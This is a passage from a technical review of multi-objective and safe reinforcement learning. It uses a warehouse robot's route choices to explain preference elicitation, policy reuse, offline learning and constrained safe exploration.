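An operator who can't give weights may still know what she would refuse. Suppose she wants the fastest route with an energy saving of at least 8. The dock averages 7, so the robot can reject it once the difference of 1 is at least two standard errors. That takes 16 tries and about 5 incidents. If the minimum were 7.1, the difference would be only 0.1, and the same rule would require 1,600 tries. A minimum close to what some policy achieves is as hard to settle as a tie between two policies.

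The minimum rules out the dock only if the robot has to keep to one route. If it may choose at random, an even mixture of corridor and dock saves exactly 8 on energy on average and is faster than the corridor alone, so the robot would use the dock on half its runs. A minimum of 5 on speed would exclude the corridor and leave the dock as the best choice. Minimum reward levels express what the operator will accept, and an acceptable route may still be unsafe.

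In tasks with many steps, a minimum makes learning harder. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out that a total can reach the minimum and later fall below it, so nobody can score a run until it ends. An agent that receives only this final score gets very little feedback. If the environment is random, the best action also depends on the rewards collected so far, so the agent has to include them in its state. In the warehouse with 100 states, tracking ten levels of energy used so far would make 1,000 combinations. Exploring each one separately would take about ten times as many runs, although a better learner could use the fact that the running total doesn't change where an action leads.

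### The fair part of the front

When each objective is the benefit to a different group of people, a designer may want only the policies that share the benefits fairly. Michailidis and colleagues select them with *Lorenz dominance*, a criterion economists use to compare distributions of income. It sorts the values of a vector return from smallest to largest and replaces each with the running total:

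$$L(\mathbf{v}) = \left(v_{(1)},\ v_{(1)}+v_{(2)},\ \ldots,\ v_{(1)}+\cdots+v_{(d)}\right)$$

One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its running totals, summed from the smallest value to the largest, dominate the other's in the ordinary sense. For example, (8, 0) gives (0, 8) and (5, 3) gives (3, 8), so the more equal split Lorenz-dominates. In the example with ten decisions, only (511, 512) and (512, 511) remain out of 1,024 points. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 relaxes the criterion. At 0 it is the full Lorenz rule, and at 1 it compares only the sorted values, which keeps more policies.

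Lorenz dominance can still keep very unequal policies. Neither (8, 0) nor (3, 4) Lorenz-dominates the other, because (8, 0) has the larger total and (3, 4) has the larger minimum. Michailidis and colleagues address this by steering the learner towards a balanced target.

Lorenz Conditioned Networks (LCN) was tested on planning a transport line in Xi'an and Amsterdam. The agent extends the line one grid cell at a time, and each reward is the share of one group's travel demand that the line meets, with groups defined by house prices. LCN was compared with Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), the method it derives from. In Xi'an, LCN kept fewer than ten policies however many groups there were. With more than seven objectives, PCN's hypervolume collapsed and LCN's did not, even though LCN aims at a smaller part of the front. Every method had at most 30,000 training steps, so the experiment shows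 that a narrower target can give better results from the same amount of exploration. It doesn't measure how many fewer steps LCN would need to reach a given result.

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* instead uses a welfare score that gives the largest weight to the worst-performing objective. With weights of 2 and 1, returns of (3, 1) score 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 and returns of (2, 3) score 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7. Its methods had the highest welfare scores in three simulated tasks, but they train on preferences sampled from the entire range, so the results are not evidence of reduced exploration.

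The paper also claims that linear weights are enough to find the fair policies. This is true if the agent may mix policies at random, but not if its policy must be deterministic. In White's example, three actions have returns of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and the welfare function gives a weight of 0.8 to the smaller return and 0.2 to the larger. The action with returns (1, 1) has the highest welfare, 1 compared with 0.6 for the others, but no linear weighting selects that action.

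Fairness is the wrong criterion for the robot, because its objectives are speed and energy saving, not people with a claim to equal treatment. The running totals are (2, 11) for the corridor, (5, 11) for the aisle and (7, 16) for the dock, so the dock Lorenz-dominates both other routes at every setting of λ. Applying Lorenz dominance therefore removes the only harmless route.

### Asking while the agent learns

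An agent can also narrow the weights during training by asking someone to compare what it has done. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, combine this with learning the rewards themselves from demonstrations. Their method works as follows:

1. For each person who has demonstrated the task, it learns a reward function under which that person's behaviour looks good. The designer can add a reward of her own for the main task.
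2. It starts with a probability distribution over the weights on these rewards, in which all allowed weights are equally likely.
3. It trains one policy for a while, using the average weights under the current distribution.
4. From the runs it makes during this training, it picks a pair for which either answer would rule out many weights, and asks a person which run is better.
5. It updates the distribution with the answer and returns to step 3.

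The update assumes that people usually prefer the run with the higher weighted score but sometimes choose the other, especially when the scores are close. If $\mathbf{r}(\tau)$ is the total reward vector of run $\tau$, the probability of preferring run $i$ to run $j$ is

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_i)}}{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_i)}+e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_j)}}$$

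Suppose the robot begins with every speed weight from 0 to 1 equally likely and shows the operator a typical run through the corridor, (2, 9), and one through the dock, (9, 7). If she prefers the corridor, the probability that her speed weight is below 0.15 rises from 15% to about 50%. Asking her requires one run through the dock, which causes 0.3 incidents on average. The result depends on the reward units, since larger numbers would make the same answer look more decisive. MORAL reduces this problem by dividing each learned reward by the return of a policy that imitates the demonstrator.

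Peschl and colleagues tested the method in two small grid worlds, where a program answered the questions about which run was better. In Emergency, an agent can help six lost people or stand at a fire extinguisher, which earns the designer's reward. It learned about helping from 50 demonstrations. The program always chose the run that saved more people and used time at the extinguisher to break ties. After 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. After ten questions, it already saved everyone consistently but spent less time at the extinguisher.

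Peschl and colleagues also trained a baseline that learns a single reward from comparisons alone. It used 1,000 questions and 12 million training steps, while MORAL used 25 questions and 6 million steps, half of them for learning from the demonstrations. The baseline saved almost as many people but scored only 12 on the fire. It had neither the demonstrations nor the designer's reward, so we can infer little from the gap about how much the questions alone contributed. Peschl and colleagues didn't compare MORAL's exploration with that of a full-front learner.

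In Delivery, the agent has 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles in a room that also contains vases. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned tiles, and both avoided the vases. Peschl and colleagues trained the agent for many target ratios between the three tasks, asking 25 questions each time, and most of the resulting policies matched their target closely. But the agent broke more vases when the answers favoured deliveries, because the designer's delivery reward ignored vases.

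Peschl and colleagues also tried to corrupt the agent by always preferring the run that broke more vases. When the agent used only the two demonstrators' rewards, breakages still fell during training, because both rewards discourage breaking vases and no weighting of them favours it. They stress that this protection requires every reward to encourage safe behaviour. Neither the robot's speed reward nor its energy reward accounts for damage, so no set of answers about them could teach it to avoid the dock to prevent damage.

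The choice of questions mattered. When the agent asked about random pairs of runs, 50 questions gave a worse match to the target than 25. Making a tenth of the answers random sharply worsened the match, but well-chosen questions with 30% random answers still did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers. Real people's mistakes may be more systematic than the random ones in this test.

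MORAL's main weakness for a designer is that it queries the operator only about runs the current policy produces. If the robot now always takes the corridor, the operator never sees a dock run and cannot indicate that she would prefer one. Peschl and colleagues suggest using a separate exploration policy to find better queries, but this would bring back some of the exploration that querying the operator was meant to avoid.

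### When the narrowing is wrong

The operator may have misjudged what she wanted, or the warehouse may get a new owner. Hayes and colleagues warn that an agent that then has to adapt will perform below its best until it has finished adapting, while one that learned a suitable set of policies in advance will avoid this loss.

How much the robot has to relearn depends on the new weight. Suppose it prepared for weights below 0.15 by trying the corridor and the dock 152 times each. If the weight turns out to be 0.4, the dock leads by 1.6, and 25 tries of each route are enough to detect that. Because the robot recorded speed and energy saving separately, it can rescore its old runs and switch without exploring. If the weight turns out to be 0.25, the dock leads by only 0.25, and detecting that takes 1,024 tries of each route. The robot then needs another 872 tries at the dock, now in a working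 warehouse, with about 262 incidents.

Old records are less useful in a larger environment, because an agent trained on a narrow range of weights may never have entered the areas that matter at other weights. They are useless for an objective that nobody recorded, so if the new owner cares about noise, the robot has to drive every route again.

For the robot with three routes, postponing the exploration doesn't increase the total number of tries, so the comparison with learning the whole front at the start is simple. Preparing for weights below 0.15 avoids 1,920 − 46 = 1,874 incidents now. Let $p$ be the probability that the operator later needs the whole front after all, and let $k$ be how many times worse an incident is after deployment than during training. The expected cost of waiting is then $1{,}874\,pk$, so narrowing the range causes less expected harm whenever

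$$pk < 1$$

If the warehouse can keep staff out of the dock during training but not afterwards, it might set $k$ at 5. Learning only part of the front would then be less harmful only if the chance of needing the rest was below one in five.

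## Getting more trade-offs from less interaction

Asking the operator what she can rule out reduces how much the agent has to learn. A designer can also reduce the amount of interaction, either by using each run to learn about many preferences or by learning from existing runs.

### Rescoring a recorded step

The warehouse robot's trip can be split into two steps. The robot first drives from the shelves to a junction, then turns into the corridor, the main aisle or the loading dock. The drive to the junction earns (1, 2) for speed and energy saving. The rest of the trip earns (1, 7) through the corridor and (8, 5) through the dock, so the totals are still (2, 9) and (9, 7).

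For the first step, the robot records the state it left, its action, the whole reward vector and the state it reached. Q-learning then adds the reward to the value of the best way on from the junction, and which way is best depends on the weight:

| Speed weight | Corridor's score from the junction | Dock's score from the junction | New estimate for the first step | Score of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
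| 0.1 | 6.4 | 5.3 | (1, 2) + (1, 7) = (2, 9) | 8.3 |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 6.2 | (1, 2) + (8, 5) = (9, 7) | 7.8 |

The robot can use one recorded drive for both updates, whatever weight it was using during the drive. If it had stored only the blended reward of 1.9 at a weight of 0.1, it could not work out the reward at 0.4. Rewards of (1, 2) and (10, 1) both give 1.9 at a weight of 0.1, but at 0.4 the first gives 1.6 and the second gives 4.6.

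The number of runs this saves depends on what the designer would have done otherwise. With eleven speed weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 2, the earlier rule requires 1,600 tries of the dock at the hardest weight, 0.2, and 253 across the other ten. A robot that starts afresh at each weight and stops as soon as it can makes 1,853 tries. One that reuses its records still needs 1,600 for the hardest weight but no more for the others, a saving of 14%. If the designer would otherwise have allowed 1,600 tries for every weight, reuse cuts the total from 17,600 to 1,600.

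### One network for every preference

A *preference-conditioned* network takes the preference vector as part of its input. Given a state and a preference, it outputs a vector value for each action, so one network can represent the policies for all preferences. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, train such a network with envelope Q-learning, the method that appeared as Envelope in the earlier comparisons:

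1. At the start of each run, the agent draws a preference at random. It then mostly takes the best actions for that preference, with some random ones.
2. It stores every step with its reward vector.
3. For each update, it draws a batch of stored steps and a separate batch of preferences, and calculates a target for every pairing. For example, 32 steps and 8 preferences give 256 targets.
4. Each target is the reward vector plus the discounted value of the best way on. To find that value, the agent compares the network's estimates under all the preferences in the batch, and scores them with the preference in the pairing.

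A simpler *scalarised* update uses only the estimates for the preference in the pairing. Suppose the network correctly values the dock at (8, 5) from the junction when the speed weight is 0.9, but still values it at (3, 5) when the weight is 0.4. At 0.4, the scalarised update scores the dock at 4.2 and the corridor at 4.6, so it picks the corridor. The envelope update also uses the (8, 5) estimate, which scores 6.2 at a weight of 0.4, so it picks the dock.

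Yang and colleagues prove that repeated exact envelope updates converge to the best achievable score for every linear preference. The proof does not cover a neural network trained on small batches. With such a network, taking the maximum over many estimates can also spread mistakes. If the network overestimates the value of the dock at one weight, updates at other weights can copy the error until the robot goes to the dock and corrects it.

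The clearest gain came in fruit tree navigation, where an agent walks down a branching tree to one of 64 leaves. Each leaf has rewards for six nutrients and is the best choice under some preference. Yang and colleagues score coverage from 0 to 1, combining the share of optimal returns the agent found with the share of its returns that were optimal. The envelope method scored 0.987 and the scalarised method 0.914. In a version of Super Mario Bros. with five rewards, the envelope method averaged 321 and the scalarised method 163, but the standard deviations across runs were large, at 147 and 78. On Deep Sea Treasure the two methods had almost the same coverage, at 0.994 and 0.989. Yang and colleagues used a convex front for that task, which helps explain why the envelope method did so much worse on the version Röpke and colleagues used, where the front has dents.

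Drawing more preferences for each update improved coverage of the fruit tree without extra runs, and the envelope method needed fewer preferences than the scalarised one to reach the same error. But both methods had 5,000 runs, or about 78 for each of the tree's 64 leaves, so the experiment measures how well an agent uses plentiful data and does not test whether it could fail to visit some leaves.

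Yang and colleagues also tried to recover a hidden preference from a single blended reward. They kept the trained network fixed and searched for the weights under which it earned the most reward. In the fruit tree task, the search put most of the weight on the right nutrient within 15 runs. In Super Mario, after 100 runs, it gave the right reward the largest weight in only three of five variants.

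### Combining policies already learned

An agent that already has a few policies can sometimes combine them into a better one for a new preference without further training. In each state, *generalised policy improvement* looks up the vector value of each available action under every policy, scores these values with the new preference's weights, and selects the action with the highest score.

Suppose a delivery has two legs, and the robot can drive each of them fast or slowly:

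| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| First leg | (6, 2) | (1, 4) |
| Second leg | (3, 1) | (2, 5) |

A policy trained for speed always drives fast and earns (9, 3) for speed and energy saving. A policy trained for energy saving always drives slowly and earns (3, 9). With equal weights, both score 6. At the start, however, the robot can estimate that driving the first leg fast and then following the slow policy would earn (8, 7), which scores 7.5. It therefore follows this combined policy, which it never trained. Off-policy learning provides the estimate by adding the reward for a fast first leg to the value of a slow second leg.

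With accurate values, the combined policy is at least as good as the best known policy from every state. Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, also bound how far it can fall short of the optimum for a new preference $\mathbf{w}$:

$$\text{loss} \leq \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(r_{\max}\,\min_i\|\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_i\| + \delta\right)$$

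Here $r_{\max}$ is the length of the largest reward vector, the $\mathbf{w}_i$ are the preferences the agent has trained for, and δ is the largest error in the policies for those preferences. If γ is 0.99, $r_{\max}$ is 1, δ is 0 and the nearest trained preference is 0.1 away, the loss is at most 20. Returns cannot exceed 100 in this case. δ must cover the error at every state and action, including those the agent has hardly tried, so a few poorly explored states or actions can make the bound useless.

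Alegre and colleagues use the gain from combining policies to choose the next preference to train. This method is GPI-LS, which appeared in the earlier comparisons. Their second method, GPI-PD, adds a learned model of the environment.

### Replacing real trials with simulated ones

A *model-based* learner predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action, and trains on both real and simulated steps. GPI-PD uses a group of neural networks to predict the whole reward vector, so the same model works for every preference. It starts more of its simulations from states where combining the known policies would change the current estimate most, since updates there are likely to help most.

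On Deep Sea Treasure, with 4,000 steps of interaction per round, GPI-LS and GPI-PD quickly came close to the best possible score for every preference, and GPI-PD improved more in each round. A method that chose its preferences by optimistic linear support settled on a worse set of policies, because it kept adding ones that were not fully trained. The results on Minecart were similar.

On the two-objective hopper, Alegre and colleagues allowed PGMORL, the evolutionary method, ten times as many interactions as their own methods, but it still had a lower expected utility. Their methods beat PGMORL with or without the learned model, so the model does not explain the tenfold reduction in interactions. Some of the reduction may come from the underlying algorithm, because PGMORL's agents learn with PPO, which is on-policy, while Alegre and colleagues adapted TD3, which can learn repeatedly from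 past interactions.

GPI-PD starts with the extreme weights, so it would still send the warehouse robot to the dock early. Once the robot has been there, it can simulate further dock trips without damaging anything, but the simulations are only as accurate as the data from its real trips. After ten real trips, the estimated damage rate has a standard error of about 0.14. Even a million simulated trips would not reduce that error, because they would only reproduce the estimated rate. After five real trips, there is a one-in-six chance that the robot has had no incident, and its model might then predict no damage at the dock.

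### Learning from records alone

*Offline* learning uses a fixed set of recorded runs and no new interaction. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduces D4MORL, a dataset of 1.8 million such runs on six simulated robot tasks. The "expert" runs come from policies that PGMORL trained for many preferences. In the "amateur" runs, Zhu and colleagues randomly disturbed 65% of the experts' actions.

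Their method, PEDA, trains a network to predict the recorded action from the state, the preference and the returns earned over the rest of the run. In use, the operator gives a preference, and the agent gives the network target returns to match. PEDA learns from the records which returns go with each preference, such as (2, 9) for a speed weight of 0.1. The agent cannot use the maximum on every objective as its target, because the warehouse robot has no policy that earns (9, 9), and the network has no recorded run to learn from for that target.

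PEDA's best version overall is a simple feed-forward network. The table gives its hypervolume as a percentage of the hypervolume of the policies that produced its training data.

| Task | Expert data | Amateur data |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 101% | 108% |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 102% |
| Hopper, 2 objectives | 97% | 89% |
| Hopper, 3 objectives | 92% | 90% |
| Swimmer | 100% | 132% |
| Walker | 99% | 100% |

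The network trained on amateur data reached a lower hypervolume than the undisturbed experts in all six tasks, even the swimmer, where the 132% looks like a large improvement on the data. It may have recovered the experts' behaviour by averaging out the disturbances, without finding any new trade-offs.

Producing the records also took a lot of interaction. They contain about 867 million steps, not counting the interaction PGMORL needed to train the experts, which numbered 2,445 for the three-objective hopper alone. PEDA shows that one network can reproduce a front that another method has already explored. The results above are for records that cover a wide range of preferences. Zhu and colleagues also made sets with narrower ranges and expected the narrowest to be the hardest to learn from.

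*Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour and reports a higher hypervolume than PEDA on the amateur data. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that most offline multi-objective methods still rely on linear weights and proposes a framework for non-linear preferences.

Offline methods suit medicine because a learner cannot experiment on patients. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) compares three multi-objective methods with three single-objective ones on intensive-care records, with survival and a short stay as the objectives. The learned policies must also be evaluated from these records, by estimating what would have happened had clinicians followed them.

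### Doing no worse than the recorded policy

Someone who already has a working policy may want improvements only if they carry little risk of making anything worse. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, assume that one known policy produced all the records. Call it the *logging policy*, $\pi_b$. They maximise the user's weighted sum of returns among policies π that satisfy

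$$P\left(V_k^{\pi}-V_k^{\pi_b}>-\zeta\ \text{ for every objective } k \mid \text{data}\right)>1-\delta$$

where ζ is a small permitted loss and δ the permitted chance of failure. Even if the user chooses her weights badly, no single objective should get noticeably worse.

Their method S-OPT imposes two limits in each state. It multiplies every change in an action's probability by an error term, which is large when the records contain few examples of that action, and requires the total to stay below a limit ε. It also requires the new choice of actions to be at least as good as the old one on every objective, according to the estimates. Satija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy satisfies

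$$V_k^{\pi}-V_k^{\pi_b}\ \geq\ -\frac{\varepsilon\,v_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

for every objective and from every state, where $v_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. Additional objectives hardly weaken the result, because the error terms grow only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

However, the proven margin is very wide. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, the permitted loss is $100\,\varepsilon\,v_{\max}$. The values of two policies can never differ by more than $2v_{\max}$, so the guarantee excludes no policy unless ε is below 0.02. Satija and colleagues ran S-OPT with ε at 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so only the experiments support its safety at the two larger settings.

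The experiments used 100 random grid worlds in which an agent must reach a goal quickly and stay out of pits. The data sets contained between 10 and 2,000 recorded runs. A method failed if its policy was slower than the logging policy or entered more pits. Maximising the weighted sum alone failed often, however much data it had. Requiring an estimated improvement on every objective, without allowing for errors in the estimates, failed often on small data sets and less often on large ones. S-OPT kept failures below the permitted 10% at every data size, although it failed more often with ε = 1 than with 0.1. H-OPT, which tests each candidate policy on held-out records, also stayed below 10%, but S-OPT with well-chosen settings improved more from the same data.

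Satija and colleagues then used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The agent chose among 25 dose combinations. One reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, and the other was −10 for each treatment that clinicians had rarely given in the same situation. The table shows returns estimated from the records. Its last column gives the average penalty for rare treatments, so lower is better.

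| Policy | Survival return | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only, no limits | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only, S-OPT | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Equal weights, no limits | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Equal weights, S-OPT | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The limits made a large difference when the user cared only about survival and almost none when her weights already discouraged rare treatments. The estimate of 97.7 is suspect because it is close to the maximum of 100 and belongs to the policy that relies most on treatments with little data. Satija and colleagues warn that their estimates are a proxy and that the policies are not ready for use in a hospital.

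Deleting the rare treatments from the records worked much worse than penalising them. When Satija and colleagues removed every treatment with fewer than 100 examples, a learner that maximised survival alone reached an estimated return of 11.3. The estimate was 86.8 when they kept those treatments and penalised them.

This kind of safety also excludes much of the front, because S-OPT can only move to policies that match or beat the logging policy on every objective. If a driver always took the corridor, the robot cannot switch, because every other route saves less energy. If he always took the main aisle, which earns (5, 6), the robot may switch to the dock or to any mixture that uses the dock on at least 3/7 of its runs. Once damage counts as an objective, none of these switches is allowed, because they all cause damage more often than the aisle, which does so in only 5% of runs. If the driver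 was reckless, the requirement allows the robot to be equally reckless.

### Starting from demonstrations

Demonstrations can help an agent that still explores. An agent that starts by acting at random may almost never reach a distant reward. If only one of two actions is right at each of 20 steps and any mistake ends the attempt, a random run succeeds about once in a million attempts. A demonstration can take the agent through most of those steps.

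Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in *Demonstration-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to learn policies for many preferences. The preference behind a demonstration is usually unknown, so their method works one out:

1. It replays the demonstrations, records their vector returns and discards the dominated ones.
2. It finds the weights at which the best demonstration changes, and picks the weight where the agent has most to gain.
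3. The best demonstration for that weight controls the first part of each run, and the learner controls the rest.
4. When the learner does well enough, it takes over a few steps earlier.
5. If a run turns out better than the demonstrations, the method adds it to them and removes any that it dominates.

In the 20-step example, the learner would first have to get only the last step right, then the last two, and so on, which might take a few dozen runs instead of a million. The fifth step keeps mediocre demonstrations from limiting what the agent can learn.

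In tests on Deep Sea Treasure, Minecart and the two-objective hopper, the method learned faster than GPI-LS and GPI-PD and ended with a higher expected utility, although GPI-PD was ahead at the first evaluation on the hopper. The comparison favours demonstrations because Lu and colleagues shortened the runs to make exploration harder, and GPI-LS and GPI-PD had no demonstrations to learn from. The hopper demonstrations also came from a partly trained agent, so a full count of the interaction should include that agent's training.

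Demonstrations don't make the exploration safe. A guide can bring the robot to the junction without an accident, but the learner then chooses the turn, and by the end of training it controls the whole run.

### Averaging language models

Developers of large language models often train them further on rewards for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Training a separate model for every trade-off would be very expensive. In their overview of pluralistic alignment, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues describe an alternative by Ramé and colleagues, called *Rewarded soups*. The developer makes one copy of a pretrained model for each reward and trains each copy on its own reward. For a trade-off in between, she averages the copies' parameters:

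$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2$$

If a parameter is 0.2 in one copy and 0.6 in the other, an even average sets it to 0.4. With two rewards, averaging requires two rounds of training instead of the eleven needed for weights in steps of 0.1. With ten rewards, it requires ten rounds instead of 92,378. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues think tasks with many objectives may require this sort of innovation, since most existing algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives.

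An averaged model is a new policy. Its returns can lie above or below the straight line between the originals' returns, unlike those of a coin toss between the two models, so the developer still has to sample its output to find out how good it is.

The method also starts from the ends of the front, so a developer who wants a mostly harmless and somewhat helpful model must first train one copy for helpfulness alone.

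### What the records leave out

An agent cannot learn from any form of reuse what happens in a place nobody has tried. If two warehouses differ only in their docks, and the records include no dock runs, the records could have come from either warehouse. A learner would therefore return the same policies for both, and if the docks differ enough, those policies must be wrong for one of them. An assumption about how docks resemble other places can help, as in the linear environments of Wagenmaker and colleagues, where data from one state carries over to similar ones. But a designer cannot check that assumption for the dock without sending something there.

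A little data can be nearly as bad as none. The careful driver from the earlier example took the corridor 1,000 times and the dock once. With a standard deviation of 2 per run, the standard error of the average score is 0.06 for the corridor and 2 for the dock. At a speed weight of 0.1, the corridor is better by 1.1 on average. But if scores follow a normal distribution, there is a 29% chance that the single dock run scored higher than the corridor's average, in which case a learner that picks the highest average would choose the dock.

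Many offline methods guard against this by marking down uncertain options. If the robot subtracts two standard errors from each average, the chance of wrongly choosing the dock falls below 1%. But the robot would also often reject the dock when it is the better choice for the operator. At a speed weight of 0.4, the dock is better by 1.6, but the cautious robot would choose it only 13% of the time.

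Evaluating a policy from recorded runs has the same weakness. A common method gives more weight to the runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce. For a policy that always takes the dock, the estimate depends entirely on one run, which has a 70% chance of showing no damage.

Learning the whole front requires 6,400 runs of each route. The driver's records let the robot skip 1,000 runs through the corridor and one through the dock. The expected number of incidents at the dock falls only from 1,920 to 1,919.7, because a careful driver's records mostly replace runs that would have been harmless.

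## Exploring only with policies known to be safe

Existing records can't replace trips to the loading dock, so the warehouse robot has to make some of those trips itself. A designer can still limit how much damage it does per run while it learns. The standard model for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds one or more costs to the rewards and sets a limit on each cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \left(V_1^{\pi},\ldots,V_m^{\pi}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_j^{\pi}\leq\tau_j\ \text{ for every constraint } j$$

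$C_j^{\pi}$ is the expected cost of type $j$ in one run of policy $\pi$, and $\tau_j$ is the limit on that cost. A policy's *constraint violation* is the largest amount by which any of its expected costs exceeds the corresponding limit, or zero if none does. A policy is *safe* if its violation is zero.

For the robot, let a run cost 1 if it causes damage and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected cost is the damage rate. Suppose the warehouse sets the limit at 0.05, or one damaging run in 20. The wall corridor (0) and the main aisle (0.05) meet the limit, but the dock (0.30) does not.

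### The safe Pareto front

The *safe Pareto front* is the Pareto front computed only among policies that satisfy the safety constraints. Li and colleagues point out in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that learning the ordinary front and then deleting the unsafe policies can miss part of the safe front, because an unsafe policy can dominate one of the best safe policies and keep it off the ordinary front.

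Suppose first that the robot must keep to one route. The ordinary front consists of the corridor and the dock. The limit forbids the dock, and deleting it leaves only the corridor. But the main aisle is also safe, and it is faster than the corridor. Only the dock dominates the aisle, so the safe front contains both the corridor and the aisle.

If the robot may choose its route at random, it can sometimes take the dock and stay within the limit. If it takes the dock with probability $p$ and the corridor otherwise, its damage rate is $0.30p$, which is within the limit when $p$ is at most 1/6.

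| Policy | Speed | Energy saving | Damage rate | Ordinary front | Safe front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wall corridor | 2 | 9 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 5/6 A and 1/6 C | 3.17 | 8.67 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| B, main aisle | 5 | 6 | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| 1/2 A and 1/2 C | 5.5 | 8 | 0.15 | Yes | No |
| C, loading dock | 9 | 7 | 0.30 | Yes | No |

The safe front consists of two straight segments, one from A to the mixture in the second row and the other from that mixture to B. Deletion keeps only the first segment, which would limit an operator to a top speed of 3.17, although the aisle allows a speed of 5 at the same damage rate.

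With linear weights, the corridor is the best safe policy when speed's weight is below 2/9, the mixture is best between 2/9 and 16/27 (about 0.59), and the aisle is best above that. A learner that ignored the limit could drop the aisle after 24 tries, losing the best safe route for anyone who mainly wants speed. A designer therefore has to apply the limit before letting the agent discard anything.

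Unlike the corners of the ordinary front, the middle corner of the safe front belongs to a random policy.

To pick out one point on the safe front, Li and colleagues use a smooth version of the Tchebycheff rule. It chooses the safe policy that minimises

$$\mu\,\log\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp\left(\frac{w_i\,(V_i^{*}+\iota-V_i^{\pi})}{\mu}\right)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on objective $i$, $V_i^{*}$ is the best value any safe policy achieves on it, and $\iota$ is a small constant. The smaller the smoothing parameter $\mu$ is, the closer the formula comes to the largest weighted shortfall. They prove that strictly positive weights can reach every point on the safe front, and that each set of weights selects only one point.

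The robot's targets are 5 for speed and 9 for energy saving. With equal weights and almost no smoothing, the rule selects a policy that takes the corridor on 5/9 of runs, the aisle on 1/3 and the dock on 1/9. This policy averages (3.78, 7.78), 1.22 short of each target. After deletion, the best this operator could get is (3.17, 8.67), 1.83 short on speed.

### What the agent must know at the start

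An agent that knows nothing about its environment can't guarantee that its first action will be safe, so every method of safe exploration relies on some prior knowledge or assumption.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) addresses mistakes that an agent can't undo. Many guarantees for exploration assume *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. This assumption fails for most physical systems, because they would break before they had explored much. Moldovan and Abbeel restrict the agent to policies that guarantee, with a chosen probability, that it can recover. The agent then follows whichever of these policies is expected to explore the most. One of their test problems was exploring Martian terrain.

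*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) introduced SafeMDP, which starts from a small set of states and actions known to be safe and gradually expands it. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at an untried point from the values at nearby points and gives the uncertainty of the prediction. The agent tries something new only if the model predicts with high confidence that it is safe. The method works in finite environments without randomness and was tested on a task in which a rover explores an unknown map. Its guarantee of recovery is similar to Moldovan and Abbeel's, but it needs less computation.

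An agent that accepts only safe states and actions would have to stay out of the dock. A limit on expected cost is looser, since it lets the robot use the dock on one run in six. But it also relies on the robot always being able to start another run, an assumption that Moldovan and Abbeel rejected.

Methods that limit expected cost usually start from a *baseline policy*, one known in advance to satisfy every safety constraint with room to spare. It doesn't have to perform well. For the robot, the baseline is taking the corridor. The *safety margin* is τ − γ, where γ is the baseline's expected cost, not the discount factor. Here the margin is 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) suggests several sources for a baseline, such as a controller that engineers already use or a policy that imitates an expert.

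### Learning for one preference

Li and colleagues present two main algorithms. The first, CSTRL, learns a policy for one preference that the operator gives in advance. It plans in terms of *occupancy measures*, which list how likely the agent is to be in each state and take each action at each step. Before each round, it does the following:

1. It averages the rewards, costs and next states recorded for each state and action. It also calculates a margin of error for each average, which shrinks with more tries.
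2. It adds the margin of error to each reward as an exploration bonus, which makes the estimates optimistic.
3. It shifts its current plan towards states and actions with high optimistic rewards, giving extra weight to objectives that are far short of their targets.
4. It replaces the result with the nearest plan that meets the safety limits when every cost is at its *lowest* plausible value. This step is called a projection, and it produces a candidate policy.
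5. It calculates the candidate's *highest* plausible cost, $u$. If $u$ is within the limit, it follows the candidate. Otherwise it tosses a weighted coin before the run and follows the baseline with probability

$$\psi=\frac{u-\tau}{u-\gamma}$$

The coin brings the expected cost down to the limit, since $(1-\psi)u+\psi\gamma=\tau$. With several constraints, the agent computes ψ for each and uses the largest. If no plan passes step 4, it follows the baseline for the whole run.

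Steps 4 and 5 use opposite assumptions about the costs. If the agent planned with the highest plausible costs, it would exclude many safe policies that it hasn't measured well. Planning with the lowest plausible costs keeps poorly measured policies available, and the coin protects against the chance that they are unsafe.

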